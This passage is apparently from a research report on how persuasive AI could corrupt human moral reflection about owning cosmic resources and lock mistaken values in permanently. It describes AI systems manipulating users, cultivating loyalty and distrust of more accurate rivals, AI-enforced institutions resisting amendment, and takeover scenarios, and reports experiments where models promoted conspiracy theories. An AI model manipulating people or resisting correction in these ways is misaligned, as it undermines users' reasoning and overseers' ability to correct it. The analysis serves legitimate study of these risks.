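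### Why these questions are easy to get wrong

Anyone who decides what to do with cosmic resources has to answer at least three questions: who should own them, which beings count morally, and how much weight to give to people who don't exist yet.

A civilisation that is wrong about which beings matter morally might never notice. Suppose it fills a distant star system with digital minds that report being happy. This could be a great achievement if the minds are conscious, but otherwise the civilisation has used up a star for nothing. The reports would be the same in both cases, and no known experiment could show whether the minds are conscious.

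There are also few experts whom everyone trusts. Suppose one future has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 80, and another has a trillion people, each with a well-being of 1, so that their lives are barely worth living. If total well-being is what matters, the second future is better, by 1,000 billion to 800 billion. Many people find that absurd and prefer to go by the average. But then it would be bad to add someone with a well-being of 70 to the first future, because this would lower the average, even though that person would have a very good life. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades without agreeing on a theory. A persuader can therefore argue for either future without saying anything false, by dwelling on the problem with the view that favors the other.

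Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that work on understanding the world, including philosophy, usually gets worse feedback than work on building technology. It also has fewer precise mathematical models, combines messier information from more fields and is more political. The essay adds that measuring whether an AI has persuaded someone is easier than measuring whether it has persuaded them of something true. A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* thought this gap was widest in philosophy. Developers can ask people whether an argument convinced them as easily in philosophy as in any other subject, but hardly anyone can say what would make a philosophical argument correct.

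Suppose a developer trains an AI by having it draft a dozen arguments and keeping the one that raters find most convincing. On average, that argument will be about 1.6 standard deviations more convincing than a typical draft. In a field where raters can check the arguments, convincingness and correctness might have a correlation of 0.9, so the chosen argument would also be about 1.5 standard deviations more correct. In a field where the correlation is only 0.1, it would be about 0.16 standard deviations more correct. This training would make the AI much more persuasive in both fields, but much more correct only in the first.

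People can make some progress on moral questions by checking the facts in an argument, looking for contradictions, and comparing its conclusion with cases they feel sure about. Argument presumably helped turn most people against slavery, which many educated people once defended. But that change took a very long time even though the victims could testify, and nobody can yet testify for the beings who might live in other galaxies.

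### Deliberate and accidental corruption

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, described two problems that could remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

An AI that sincerely tries to help could accidentally corrupt people's values by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or by answering a request for moral guidance with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. People could also use AI to change others' values deliberately. If different people own different AIs, each owner has a reason to do this, even if the others lose more than the owner gains.

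Dai argued that when manipulation is deliberate, attack is easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target now professes the desired value or acts on it, so an AI can learn from its successes. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to specify. Someone could refuse all outside messages, but they would then stop learning from other people too. That loss matters little to a ruler who wants only to spread one religion and sees no need for further thought, but it matters a lot to someone who suspects they are wrong about morality and needs to keep listening. A contest over values may therefore favour people with simple, fixed goals over those most willing to reflect.

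One objection to the accidental case is that a very capable AI that shared its user's values would also share their wish not to be corrupted, and would see the danger before they did. Dai replied that many users may not have that wish, and their AIs might inherit that indifference. Even an AI that cared might be unable to ask what its user wanted without influencing the answer. It might then do the damage it was trying to avoid, unless it were so cautious that it kept putting off useful decisions.

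Barnes similarly worries about a world that solves alignment in a narrow sense without becoming philosophically competent. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Philosophical competence is, roughly, the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones where measurement can't help. Suppose a user asks a narrowly aligned assistant for the best case that their country should own the nearest stars. The assistant obeys, doesn't lie and has no goals of its own, so its alignment hasn't failed. But the user has heard only one side and comes away more certain.

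Barnes expected ordinary commercial training to make this worse, because users tend to reward strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the arguments against it. She also warned that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could entrench its makers' biases.

Persuasive AI could damage reflection by at least five routes, which can overlap.

### Arguments chosen for their effect

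Suppose that a company wants the law to give distant resources to whoever reaches them first.

1. Its AI writes thousands of arguments for this rule, and the company keeps those that change the most minds.
2. The AI matches arguments to listeners. Someone who values liberty hears that explorers deserve what they develop, someone who cares about poverty hears that space industry would make goods cheaper, and a nationalist hears that a rival country is about to launch.
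3. Listeners have no test that would expose a bad argument, so they go by how convincing it feels.
4. Once they accept the rule, related ideas seem more plausible, such as the idea that people who stay on Earth have no claim to anything beyond it.

All of these arguments could be honest ones that sincere people have made. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AI may often persuade people by highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence, without explicit lies. This is an impression, but Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories give it some support.

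The second step is doubtful, because tailoring added little in experiments on policy. The company could instead use the arguments that work best on everyone. A bigger problem is that this route assumes one side does most of the persuading. Charities and rival governments could have their own AIs argue that cosmic resources belong to everyone, and listeners would hear both sides. Experiments that shifted people's moral judgements for a couple of weeks did not include an opponent who argued back.

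Competition between persuaders protects people less if the persuaders all get their arguments from the same source. *Sophistry on steroids?*, a philosophy paper, argues that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown, but that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when discussing moral and political issues. If campaigners for private ownership and campaigners for common ownership both ask the same few assistants for their best points, a third option that the assistants rarely mention, perhaps leaving distant galaxies alone for a million years, may never enter the debate.

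### Honest answers in unfamiliar territory

People learn moral judgement from familiar cases, such as promises, injuries and the sharing of food. AI systems also learn from examples and can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. For instance, an image classifier may confidently mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a human to notice. Dai suggested that human values may similarly make sense only in a small range of possible situations and lead to more or less random answers everywhere else.

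For example, suppose a million people ask an honest assistant how to divide a galaxy, and it applies a principle they all accept, that every person gets an equal share. This works well as long as nobody can create new people quickly. But if one of them is a digital mind that makes nine million copies of itself, that mind and its copies will own 90% of the galaxy. The assistant has not deceived anyone, but it has applied a good principle in a situation where the principle no longer does what people wanted. If the galaxy's owners then come to see copying as a virtue, the mistake will have changed their values too.

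Searching for attractive options makes such failures more likely. If an AI searches millions of possible futures for the one people would like best, it will tend to find futures they misjudge, because a future can rank first by being good or by seeming much better than it is. Addictive video games may be a mild example, since developers test many designs and keep those that players can't stop playing.

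People do have a defence, because they can reason slowly. They often notice when a situation is strange, and they have used explicit reasoning to deal with cities, money and nuclear physics, none of which existed when humans evolved. Intuition and reasoning can also check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and it isn't obvious which to trust when they disagree. If a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, the gut feeling against killing is the better guide. But a theory may be a better guide than a gut feeling that foreigners matter less.

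An honest assistant could also say that the principle of equal shares fails once minds can copy themselves. It could then set out several alternatives and recommend waiting. So this route leads to disaster only if the assistant misses the problem or people insist on an answer anyway, and people then act on that answer before anyone finds the flaw. They would have little reason to hurry over resources that will last for billions of years, unless they were racing someone else for them.

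### Blanket distrust

A persuasive AI could also damage reflection without changing anyone's values. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that this would happen through "undercutting defeat", which occurs when someone learns that their evidence is unreliable. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall loses their reason to think the wall is red, but gains no reason to think it is another colour. The paper argues that AI-generated arguments could similarly undercut beliefs that people reach by argument. It assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful.

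By Bayes' rule, the size of the effect depends on how much more often true conclusions convince people than false ones do. In the following example, a listener starts out 50% confident in a conclusion, and someone is as likely to argue for it if it is false as if it is true.

| Who wrote the argument | Chance of convincing the listener if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence the listener should have once convinced |
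|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A super-persuasive AI | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Either, with equal probability | 78% | 55% | 58% |

If the listener can't tell who wrote an argument, the last row applies even when the author was an honest human with a good case. The listener should then barely change their mind, even though the argument was good enough to justify a large change. This is correct reasoning, but if everyone does it, good arguments stop spreading and reflection stalls. Experts may lose the most, because a physicist who finds an argument about physics convincing normally has good reason to think it is right, whereas most other people already know that a clever stranger could convince them of nearly anything about physics.

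The paper also warns that super-persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they want to be true. AI can supply an expert-sounding argument for almost any position, and a general suspicion of arguments gives people an excuse to dismiss the unwelcome ones. Barnes imagined people accusing their opponents of "mindhacking" and letting their children see only material that matched the family's ideology, for fear of other people's AIs. Such isolation takes a lot of work today, but it would take much less if an AI could write every textbook and novel a closed community needed. Members who care more about their faith than about following arguments may never want to open up, though some people hope such communities would do so once they had thought things through.

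Persuasive AI may not make people distrustful, even when they should be. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI. If people keep trusting arguments that no longer deserve it, they can still change their minds, but bad arguments could corrupt their values. People could also become distrustful of only some sources and arguments. They might still trust a colleague they have known for years, or an argument in which they can check every step, such as a mathematical proof, though few arguments about which beings matter morally can be checked that way.

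Another objection is that by the time AI is this persuasive, it will also know more than any human expert, so it won't matter much whether experts can still learn from arguments. That could well be true in physics, where experiments would show whether the AI was right. But on questions of value, people would still need some reason to think the AI's conclusions were correct and not just convincing, and finding one would require the ability to learn from arguments, which they would have lost.

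### Judgement that people no longer practise

Someone might start by asking an AI about one hard moral question and end up asking it about all of them. They would get less practice at building arguments and finding flaws in them, so they would be less able to notice if the AI's advice got worse. Their own judgement would also look poor next to the AI's, which would give them a reason to rely on the AI even more.

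Forethought adds a social version of this problem. An executive with absurd beliefs usually makes bad decisions and loses money or influence. If AI makes all the decisions that matter for the executive's power, the executive can keep that power despite absurd beliefs, so people have less reason to think well and those who do no longer have an advantage. Forethought also thinks that both good and poor judgement can perpetuate themselves. People often choose to learn the truth if the choice is clear to them, but people with bad enough judgement can't tell which methods lead to it.

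Relying on AI for advice may be a loss even if the advice is right. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) connects AI's influence on how people revise their beliefs with epistemic agency, which is roughly a person's control over what they believe. People who adopted an excellent plan for the galaxy because an assistant recommended it would be lucky that the recommendation was good, since they would not have reflected on the plan and could not have told it from a terrible one.

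Experiments show that people defer to AI on moral questions, though not blindly. Landes (2026) found that AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and may have been less persuasive with bad ones. People seemed to judge each reply separately instead of going by how well the AI had done before. They may therefore use reasons mainly to spot bad advice. An adviser that never gave an obviously bad reason would pass this check whatever it recommended.

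This is evidence that people defer to AI, but not that their own reasoning declines, which the argument depends on. Many people have forgotten how to do long division without much harm, because calculators are reliable and easy to check. Moral advice is neither reliable nor easy to check. But people's skill might not decline at all if they used AI to make them defend their views. A society can also manage if only a minority keep the skill, provided that everyone else can recognise them and is willing to listen.

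### Distress and fanaticism

Thinking carefully about the far future takes time, calm and a willingness to be wrong. Someone in a delusional spiral has little of these, and their family may not have much more. Fanatics may have plenty of time and energy, but treat reconsidering their beliefs as betrayal.

In the scenario Barnes considered most likely for ten years ahead, 1% of people would have given money to an AI-assisted cult or would regularly talk with an AI that promoted one. Such a group's influence would depend on how people made decisions. In a referendum, 1% of voters could change the result only if it was very close, but a single fanatical government could block a space treaty that needed every country's consent.

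Distress is probably the least convincing part of the case. There is no evidence yet that AI has caused mass mental illness, and even mass illness would not mean that people had become bad at ethics. Someone with depression can think carefully about what matters, and a parliament can postpone a debate. Distress is more likely to affect ethical reasoning indirectly. Lonely people may rely more on an assistant, and a frightened public may demand a quick decision. Fanaticism is more worrying because it doesn't have to be common. In a contest over values, a few people with fixed goals and good AI would have the advantage that Dai described.

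### Telling corruption from moral learning

A person who changes their values after hearing an argument may have learned something or been tricked, and the two can look the same to an observer. There are at least three ways to tell them apart.

The first question, which defines value corruption, is whether the person would reject the change once they understood how it came about. The second is whether the method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. This is close to what Forethought calls asymmetric persuasion, which compares an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. The third is whether the person would have agreed to the process before it changed their values.

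Suppose a man believes that only biological beings matter. A company hopes to settle space with digital minds and claim resources on their behalf. Over several months, the company's AI assistant tells him true stories about digital minds that seem to suffer. The company picked these stories from thousands because they move people like him. He comes to believe that digital minds matter. When a journalist reveals how the company chose the stories, he is furious with the company but still thinks digital minds matter, because the stories drew his attention to something he had ignored.

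By the first criterion, he has learned something, because he stands by his new view. By the second, he has probably been corrupted, because the company could have picked stories that made him despise digital minds. The change also fails the third, because he would never have agreed to months of this. In other cases, the criteria conflict in different ways.

| Case | Stands by the change after learning how it happened | Method favours the better-supported view | Would have agreed beforehand |
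|---|---|---|---|
| A company picks stories that make a man care about digital minds | Yes | No | No |
| A slaveholder's son happens to read a former slave's memoir and turns against slavery | Yes | Yes | No |
| A believer asks an AI to get rid of her doubts, and it does | Yes | No | Yes |

Requiring people to agree to an experience beforehand protects prejudice as well as wisdom, because people with bad values would often refuse experiences that would improve them. The slaveholder's son is an example.

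All three people stand by their new values, but asking them is an unreliable test because a thorough enough change also alters the standards a person uses to judge it. A cult member may be able to describe exactly how the cult recruited them and still be grateful for it.

Researchers can test the method by randomly assigning people to an AI that argues for a conclusion or one that argues against it. By this test, Costello and colleagues' chatbot was no guide to the truth about conspiracy theories until the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. But the test is hard to interpret for moral questions. Lyu and colleagues' deontological and utilitarian chatbots were about equally persuasive. That may mean the conversations could push people toward any view, or it may mean there are good arguments for both views, in which case both groups learned something.

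Any criterion that depends on where a value came from has a further difficulty. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that gives people reason to doubt them. For example, humans who wanted more land and more children may have left more descendants, whether or not wanting these things was good. Someone who accepted this might give up the desire to fill the galaxy. By the first criterion, their lifelong desire would then be the corrupted value. An AI that talked humanity out of settling space could therefore be correcting an evolved bias or removing a value worth keeping, and people would need a view about ethics to say which.

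So no neutral test separates corruption from learning in every case, but the criteria can still help people decide which changes to be suspicious of. Almost anyone would call a change corruption if it fails all three, such as one that a person comes to regret after a one-sided campaign they never agreed to. If a change meets some criteria but not others, people at least have a reason to reconsider the new value before they act on it.

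### Would reaching a few people be enough?

All five routes could affect whole populations, but a small group might make the decisions. If 50 officials and executives decide who owns the rest of the solar system, it may not seem to matter whether a hundred million other people can still reason well.

Concentrating on the 50 decision-makers would be much cheaper. A $10 million campaign could spend about eight cents on each of 130 million adults, or $200,000 on each of the 50. With that much money, an AI could study everything a person had ever said in public and prepare for months. The difficulty of reaching many people, which limits mass persuasion, would not apply, but the AI would need much more persuasive power over each person.

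Powerful people are also used to lobbying. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expected AIs to be treated much like technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. Politicians listen to such advisers but don't fully trust them. The commenter thought, with low confidence, that AI persuasion of decision-makers would matter a lot only if the AI were superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making.

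The comparison with advisers works only if the advisers are independent. Suppose a minister follows the majority of five advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five get their opinion from the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The minister will also be more confident, because all five always agree. An AI that influenced the assistant would not have to persuade the minister or even speak to them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that people have a poor record of abandoning beliefs that many trusted people around them share.

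Persuading the decision-makers could therefore be enough to produce a bad decision. That decision might not last, because successors, courts and the public could resist it. Persuasion may also be unnecessary, since a small group could already have selfish or careless values, and an honest AI assistant would then help it act on them.

Widespread harm to people's reasoning would still matter if a small group made the decisions, because the public can check that group. Voters can remove leaders, journalists can expose a flawed plan, and an outsider may notice an argument that all 50 members have missed. If the public has stopped listening to arguments or no longer trusts its own judgement, the group is less likely to hear objections and has less reason to answer them. Future decision-makers and their advisers will also grow up among that public. A public that reasons well doesn't guarantee a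 good decision about cosmic resources, but without one, a small group that reasons badly would be much more dangerous.

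## Whether mistaken values could become permanent

A bad decision about cosmic resources does little harm if people can reverse it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has guessed that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the possible value. At that rate, a civilisation that achieved nothing for 1,000 years and then changed course would lose about a millionth of that value. A mistake that permanently halved the value of the future would be as bad as 500 million years of delay.

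Mistaken values are harder to reverse once laws or AI systems enforce them. A good argument may be enough to correct a false belief about which beings matter. If that belief is written into a constitution, reformers also need a majority. If an AI system enforces the constitution and resists changes to it, reformers may be unable to amend it unless the system allows the change.

Some features of the world can be locked in while others keep changing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) count a feature as locked in once people have much less reason to be uncertain about its long-run future. If one country came to dominate the world, for example, its government might still change many times, but whole classes of futures would no longer be possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that it makes little difference whether rulers can't change their minds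 or could but never will.

### Why people might decide too early

Christiano worries, in an essay on decoupling deliberation from competition, that people will settle these questions while competing with each other. He uses "deliberation" to include working out what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements, which is close to what reflection means here. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

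Suppose two countries would each like to spend 20 years deciding how to use space. If distant resources go to whoever arrives first, a country that waits may get few of them. Each therefore launches early, with whatever goals it has at the time. Competition can also change those goals, because it favours ideologies that spread easily and countries that hand decisions to an AI before they have good reason to trust its judgement.

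The countries could agree to pause the contest, but the pause would have to cover economic growth as well as war, since growth also brings power. Christiano doesn't dismiss this, but thinks people need something to rely on in the meantime. He proposes to let the competition continue and keep it away from the deliberation:

1. Each side has AI systems that faithfully work for it. They earn money, defend their owners and gather resources without committing them to any final purpose.
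2. The people think and talk at their own pace.
3. Once they know what they want, they tell the AI systems how to use the resources.

Trustees do something similar when they manage a child's inheritance until the child is old enough to spend it. If the AI systems are good enough at their job, the conclusions people reach won't depend much on who was winning while they thought. Christiano imagined most people living recognisable lives during this time and changing their norms gradually, because we have most experience with that kind of moral change. He pictured a period of ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but later said this might not be realistic.

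Persuasion makes it hard to keep deliberation separate from competition. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. If one side suspects that the other is using a more capable AI to write its arguments, it has a reason to upgrade its own AI sooner than it would like. The two sides could deliberate separately and meet again later, but by then either might have decided to deceive the other. Christiano offers no clean solution and expects the process to be "messy".

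A commenter raised a related problem: if an AI does what its operator intends, rivals have a reason to tamper with the operator's intentions. In a strange enough situation, the operator may have no clear intention, so the AI has to ask, which involves the operator in the contest with rivals again.

Decoupling has a drawback even if it works. At present, a community that reasons very badly tends to lose money and influence to others. If its AI systems protected its share of the universe, the community would keep that share however absurd its beliefs became, and everyone else could only wait for it to start reasoning better. Christiano finds this frightening, though he still favours decoupling overall.

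### Two estimates of what bad deliberation could cost

Wei Dai, who had described how AI could corrupt people's values, replied that this check might matter more than Christiano thought. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because its adherents conquered other societies or because those societies had to compete with them. People also adopt beliefs, like clothes, partly to show which group they belong to, so without competition, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do.

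Dai asked what fraction of all potential value would be lost because people fail to deliberate correctly. His answer was "easily >50%". He included losses from people who never recover from a bad idea and from people who fall for one and then ask their AI systems to lock it in.

Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. Competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. He thought the main danger behind the first 10% was the ability to lock in a poor view. He considered totalitarian government only a small part of this danger, and he wasn't sure a global democracy would do any better.

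Both men's figures are expected losses from bad deliberation of every kind, including mistakes people would make without AI, so they are not estimates of the chance that AI persuasion corrupts people's beliefs. Neither man derived his figure from data, and Christiano warned that the borders between his categories were fuzzy.

Christiano and Dai disagreed mainly about whether people eventually "snap out of" bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence of widespread permanent decline, and noted that violence and insecure property had played an essential part in many of the worst declines. Dai pointed to people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 US election was stolen, and whom he could not persuade otherwise. He asked what mechanism would change such people's minds. It's a fair question, but we can learn very little from a belief that has lasted for months about one that would have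 to last for millions of years. Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future.

Estimates for persuasion alone can be far lower. In another forum discussion, one participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its operators intend. This estimate counted only catastrophes that solving AI persuasion would have prevented with everything else unchanged. The other participant thought the risk from misaligned AI was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion.

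### Asking AI to preserve a belief

People may choose to lock in their beliefs. *Risks from AI persuasion* observes that people generally want to preserve their ideologies and impose them on others.

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, describes how this could happen in a short piece of speculative fiction that starts in 2028. Trump supporters, the far left and people in the middle each have a favourite AI for reasoning. A fourth system is more accurate than the others, but few people care because it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Many short-term decisions become very good. Meanwhile, the less accurate systems get better at keeping their users loyal, and one becomes especially good at making its users distrust the fourth.

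The systems then compete for the undecided, because money spent on them has more effect than money spent on committed believers. Eventually most people with significant resources defer to one system or another. When much more powerful AI arrives, these people hand over their growing wealth, and the systems trade with each other over what to do with the reachable universe. No AI ever disobeys its users, and Gooen assumes that humanity has broadly solved alignment.

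The weak step in the argument is the claim that users will stay with one assistant and keep the beliefs it promotes. People switch assistants today, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments a chatbot talked many people out of a conspiracy theory. A loyal user might never start such a conversation, though, and an assistant built to protect a belief could advise against it.

Later technology could make the choice harder to undo. Forethought expects people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, most easily if they exist as software. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt. Someone else might choose to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey, so they would not want to reverse the edit. Ordinary people might make similar edits under social pressure, to prove that they could never hold a view their community finds disgusting.

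Parents and companies could also choose the values of the next generation, whether biological or artificial. If moral progress has depended partly on young people who did not fully inherit their elders' views, choosing their values would remove one source of that progress. None of this technology exists yet, and Forethought thinks the tools for shaping human preferences will probably arrive late in any period of rapid AI-driven progress.

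### Claims on space

Early claims on space could last because latecomers may be unable to challenge them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought compares this to Russia's expansion from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times larger by 1900. Russia expanded partly because it had better military technology, and it still benefits from the territory. A country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, without attacking anyone.

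Settling other stars would be harder to reverse. According to Forethought, sending a one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light to each of 10 billion galaxies would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each probe would carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as Forethought suspects, whoever reached a system first could keep it indefinitely.

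Such a probe would be hard to call back. A radio signal sent one year after launch would gain on it at only 1% of the speed of light and would take 99 years to catch up. By then the probe would be 99 light years away, far past the nearest stars. A settlement could still follow instructions that arrived later, but only if its designers had built it to do so.

However, owning a galaxy does not lock in the owner's values. An owner who is still open to argument can later decide to use the galaxy well. Early claims become a permanent moral mistake only if the owner's values are also fixed, or if the probes carry out their original instructions before anyone reconsiders them. If many owners with different values divide up space, one owner's mistake affects only that owner's share.

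Rules for outer space could come much sooner than settlements there. Forethought expects major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and notes that the last significant one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which is a long time in politics but far from permanent.

### Institutions that enforce themselves

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, would remove these causes of change. It could preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

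Forethought explains how a dominant government could make its values permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then give the AGI control over the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. As the working systems learned and changed, officials or other AIs could reload the original and ask it whether the newer ones still followed the constitution. This would be like a supreme court bringing back the people who wrote its constitution to ask what they meant.

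Two rival governments could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI. The treaty could remain in force after both governments no longer wanted to keep it.

An institution could become permanent even if it did not start out that way. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. If a world government had a 10% chance of losing power each decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 38,000. But if it used each decade to halve the risk in the next, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, its chance of never losing power would be about 81%.

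The second calculation assumes that the danger keeps halving forever. Even one source of trouble that the government can't remove, such as a hidden flaw in the AGI or a quarrel among those who control it, would eventually bring the government down. The argument is therefore stronger for thousands of years than for trillions.

### Putting numbers on the loss

The expected loss from mistaken values is

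chance that reflection is corrupted × chance of lock-in before correction × share of value lost.

If the last two terms are 50% each, a 20% chance of corrupted reflection gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the future's potential value. A 50% chance gives 12.5%. All three inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and other values for the last two terms give very different results.

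| Chance that reflection is corrupted | Lock-in 10%, value lost 50% | Lock-in 50%, value lost 50% | Lock-in 90%, value lost 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 16.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 40.5% |

Dai's and Christiano's estimates belong in the body of this table, since they already include the chance of lock-in and the size of the loss. To reach Christiano's 10% for easy failures with the last two terms at 50%, the chance of corrupted reflection would have to be 40%. Those terms can't produce Dai's figure, because the expected loss would be only 25% even if corruption were certain. Someone who expects to lose more than half must therefore assume a higher chance of lock-in, or a larger loss from it, than those in the middle column.

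The second term is the chance of lock-in once reflection has already gone wrong. This may be higher than the chance of lock-in in general, because people who are certain they are right have little reason to preserve the option of changing their minds.

Also, only part of the result is due to AI persuasion. If people had a 15% chance of going wrong without persuasive AI and a 20% chance with it, the extra loss would be 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%, a quarter of the original figure.

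### Would people correct the mistake in time?

History gives some reason to expect that mistaken values would be corrected. Most empires, religions and moral certainties that once looked permanent have changed beyond recognition, and there would be billions of years in which someone might notice a mistake about cosmic resources.

Forethought replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. People have been unable to lock in the future so far because they die, can't fully control their successors' values and face constant surprises from new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but not that history will settle as the ball does.

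Some past corrections also came from force. Forethought points out that fascism was defeated in war rather than in debate. A society whose AI systems defended it against every rival would not be open to that kind of correction.

Many people who expect the effects of most actions to fade in the long run make an exception for human extinction, and also worry about AI takeover. Forethought thinks holding these views together is hard to defend. AI systems that seized power would probably build a civilisation of their own, so a takeover is a long-term disaster only if their civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone who believes it would be worse already accepts that events this century can have lasting effects on how good a civilisation is.

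Even so, Forethought expects much about the future's value to remain unsettled at the end of this century. It estimates, again as a matter of judgement, that the variance in that value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, will fall by about a third by then, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Could groups with different values trade?

People who never agree about ethics might still divide resources so that each group gets most of what it wants. Suppose a fifth of the galaxies within reach are nearby, and two groups each own half of the nearby galaxies and half of the distant ones. One group cares only about nearby galaxies, and the other wants as many galaxies as possible. If the first group trades all its distant galaxies for the other's nearby ones, it doubles its number of nearby galaxies, while the second goes from 50% of all galaxies to 80%.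 Forethought expects AI to make many more such deals possible by finding partners, checking compliance and making promises credible.

Trade is a good reply to the fear that disagreement alone will ruin the future, but a weaker reply to the fear of corrupted values, because it gives people what they ask for, however they came to want it. In Gooen's story, AI systems trade with each other very efficiently on behalf of users who believe whatever their system has taught them. And if everyone makes the same mistake, nobody will bargain for the alternative.

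Trade also requires each side to have something the other needs. Before a race for advanced AI ends, two countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Ruthless groups may also use threats instead of offers, and the technology that makes promises credible would make their threats credible too.

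### Would moral views converge?

If careful people tend to reach the same moral conclusions wherever they start, a period of corrupted reflection would matter much less, because people would still tend to reach those conclusions from a worse starting point. AI could help, and Forethought suggests that it may come to reason better than humans about philosophy and ethics.

This depends on people continuing to reflect, which lock-in could prevent. Even without lock-in, Forethought argues that people's final values could depend heavily on the first changes they choose to make to themselves. Dai is more doubtful, because he thinks that morality is largely a contest for status and that getting everyone to agree on the right way to reflect would take a philosophical breakthrough so convincing that nobody rejected it.

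Agreement would also be hard to interpret if everyone had consulted the same few assistants. It would be more convincing if groups that had deliberated separately for a century, with different assistants, reached the same conclusion. No such test exists, so convergence remains a hope, though past moral change gives it some support.

### Do cosmic outcomes matter most?

Some philosophers would reject the calculation's last term because they think that failing to create happy people harms nobody, so an empty galaxy is no loss. Others accept that a flourishing galaxy would be good but think that duties to people alive now come first, however much is at stake elsewhere. On either view, a 12.5% expected loss of cosmic value might be a minor concern next to poverty or war.

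Part of the argument holds despite this objection, because permanent mistakes could include oppressing people who do exist or creating enormous numbers of beings who suffer. Many people who think we have no duty to create happy lives still think it is wrong to create miserable ones.

Defenders of the premise also argue from uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that cosmic outcomes matter this much might still give them great weight, because the stakes would be so large if they did. Critics distrust this reasoning, since anyone could use it to make a doubtful theory outweigh everything else by claiming large enough stakes.

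Forethought itself lists population ethics and the ethics of infinite quantities among the subjects humanity does not yet fully understand. This ignorance is a reason to delay irreversible decisions about distant galaxies. People who reject the premise could agree to wait without putting those galaxies ahead of the needs of people alive today.

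## What could limit the harm

A safeguard at one stage can prevent later mistakes, even if the earlier harms remain. The evidence for safeguards, like the evidence for the dangers, is weaker for the later stages.

| Link | Possible safeguards | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Accuracy rules, refusals, limits on length and speed | Randomised experiments |
| Reach | Identity checks, rules that campaigns must name their sponsors | Mostly argument |
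| Lasting belief change | Warnings about what a chatbot is trying to do | Randomised experiments, but only on immediate effects |
| Psychological and cultural harm | Crisis responses, less flattery, age limits | Developers' tests of chatbots' replies |
| Damaged reflection | AI tools that check claims, filter messages or support reflection | A few experiments on simpler tasks |
| Permanent mistakes | Agreements to delay decisions | Argument alone |

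### Accuracy rules and refusals

Telling a chatbot to use only accurate arguments is easy. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, this instruction made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but not at arguing against them. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The rule doesn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with true facts. Under the rule, belief in the theory still rose by about five points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Software can check claims one at a time, but it can't detect when a set of true claims gives a false impression without some information about the right conclusion.

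A model can also refuse to argue for a falsehood at all. Costello and colleagues asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, allowing them to invent evidence, and found that refusals differed enormously between developers.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% |
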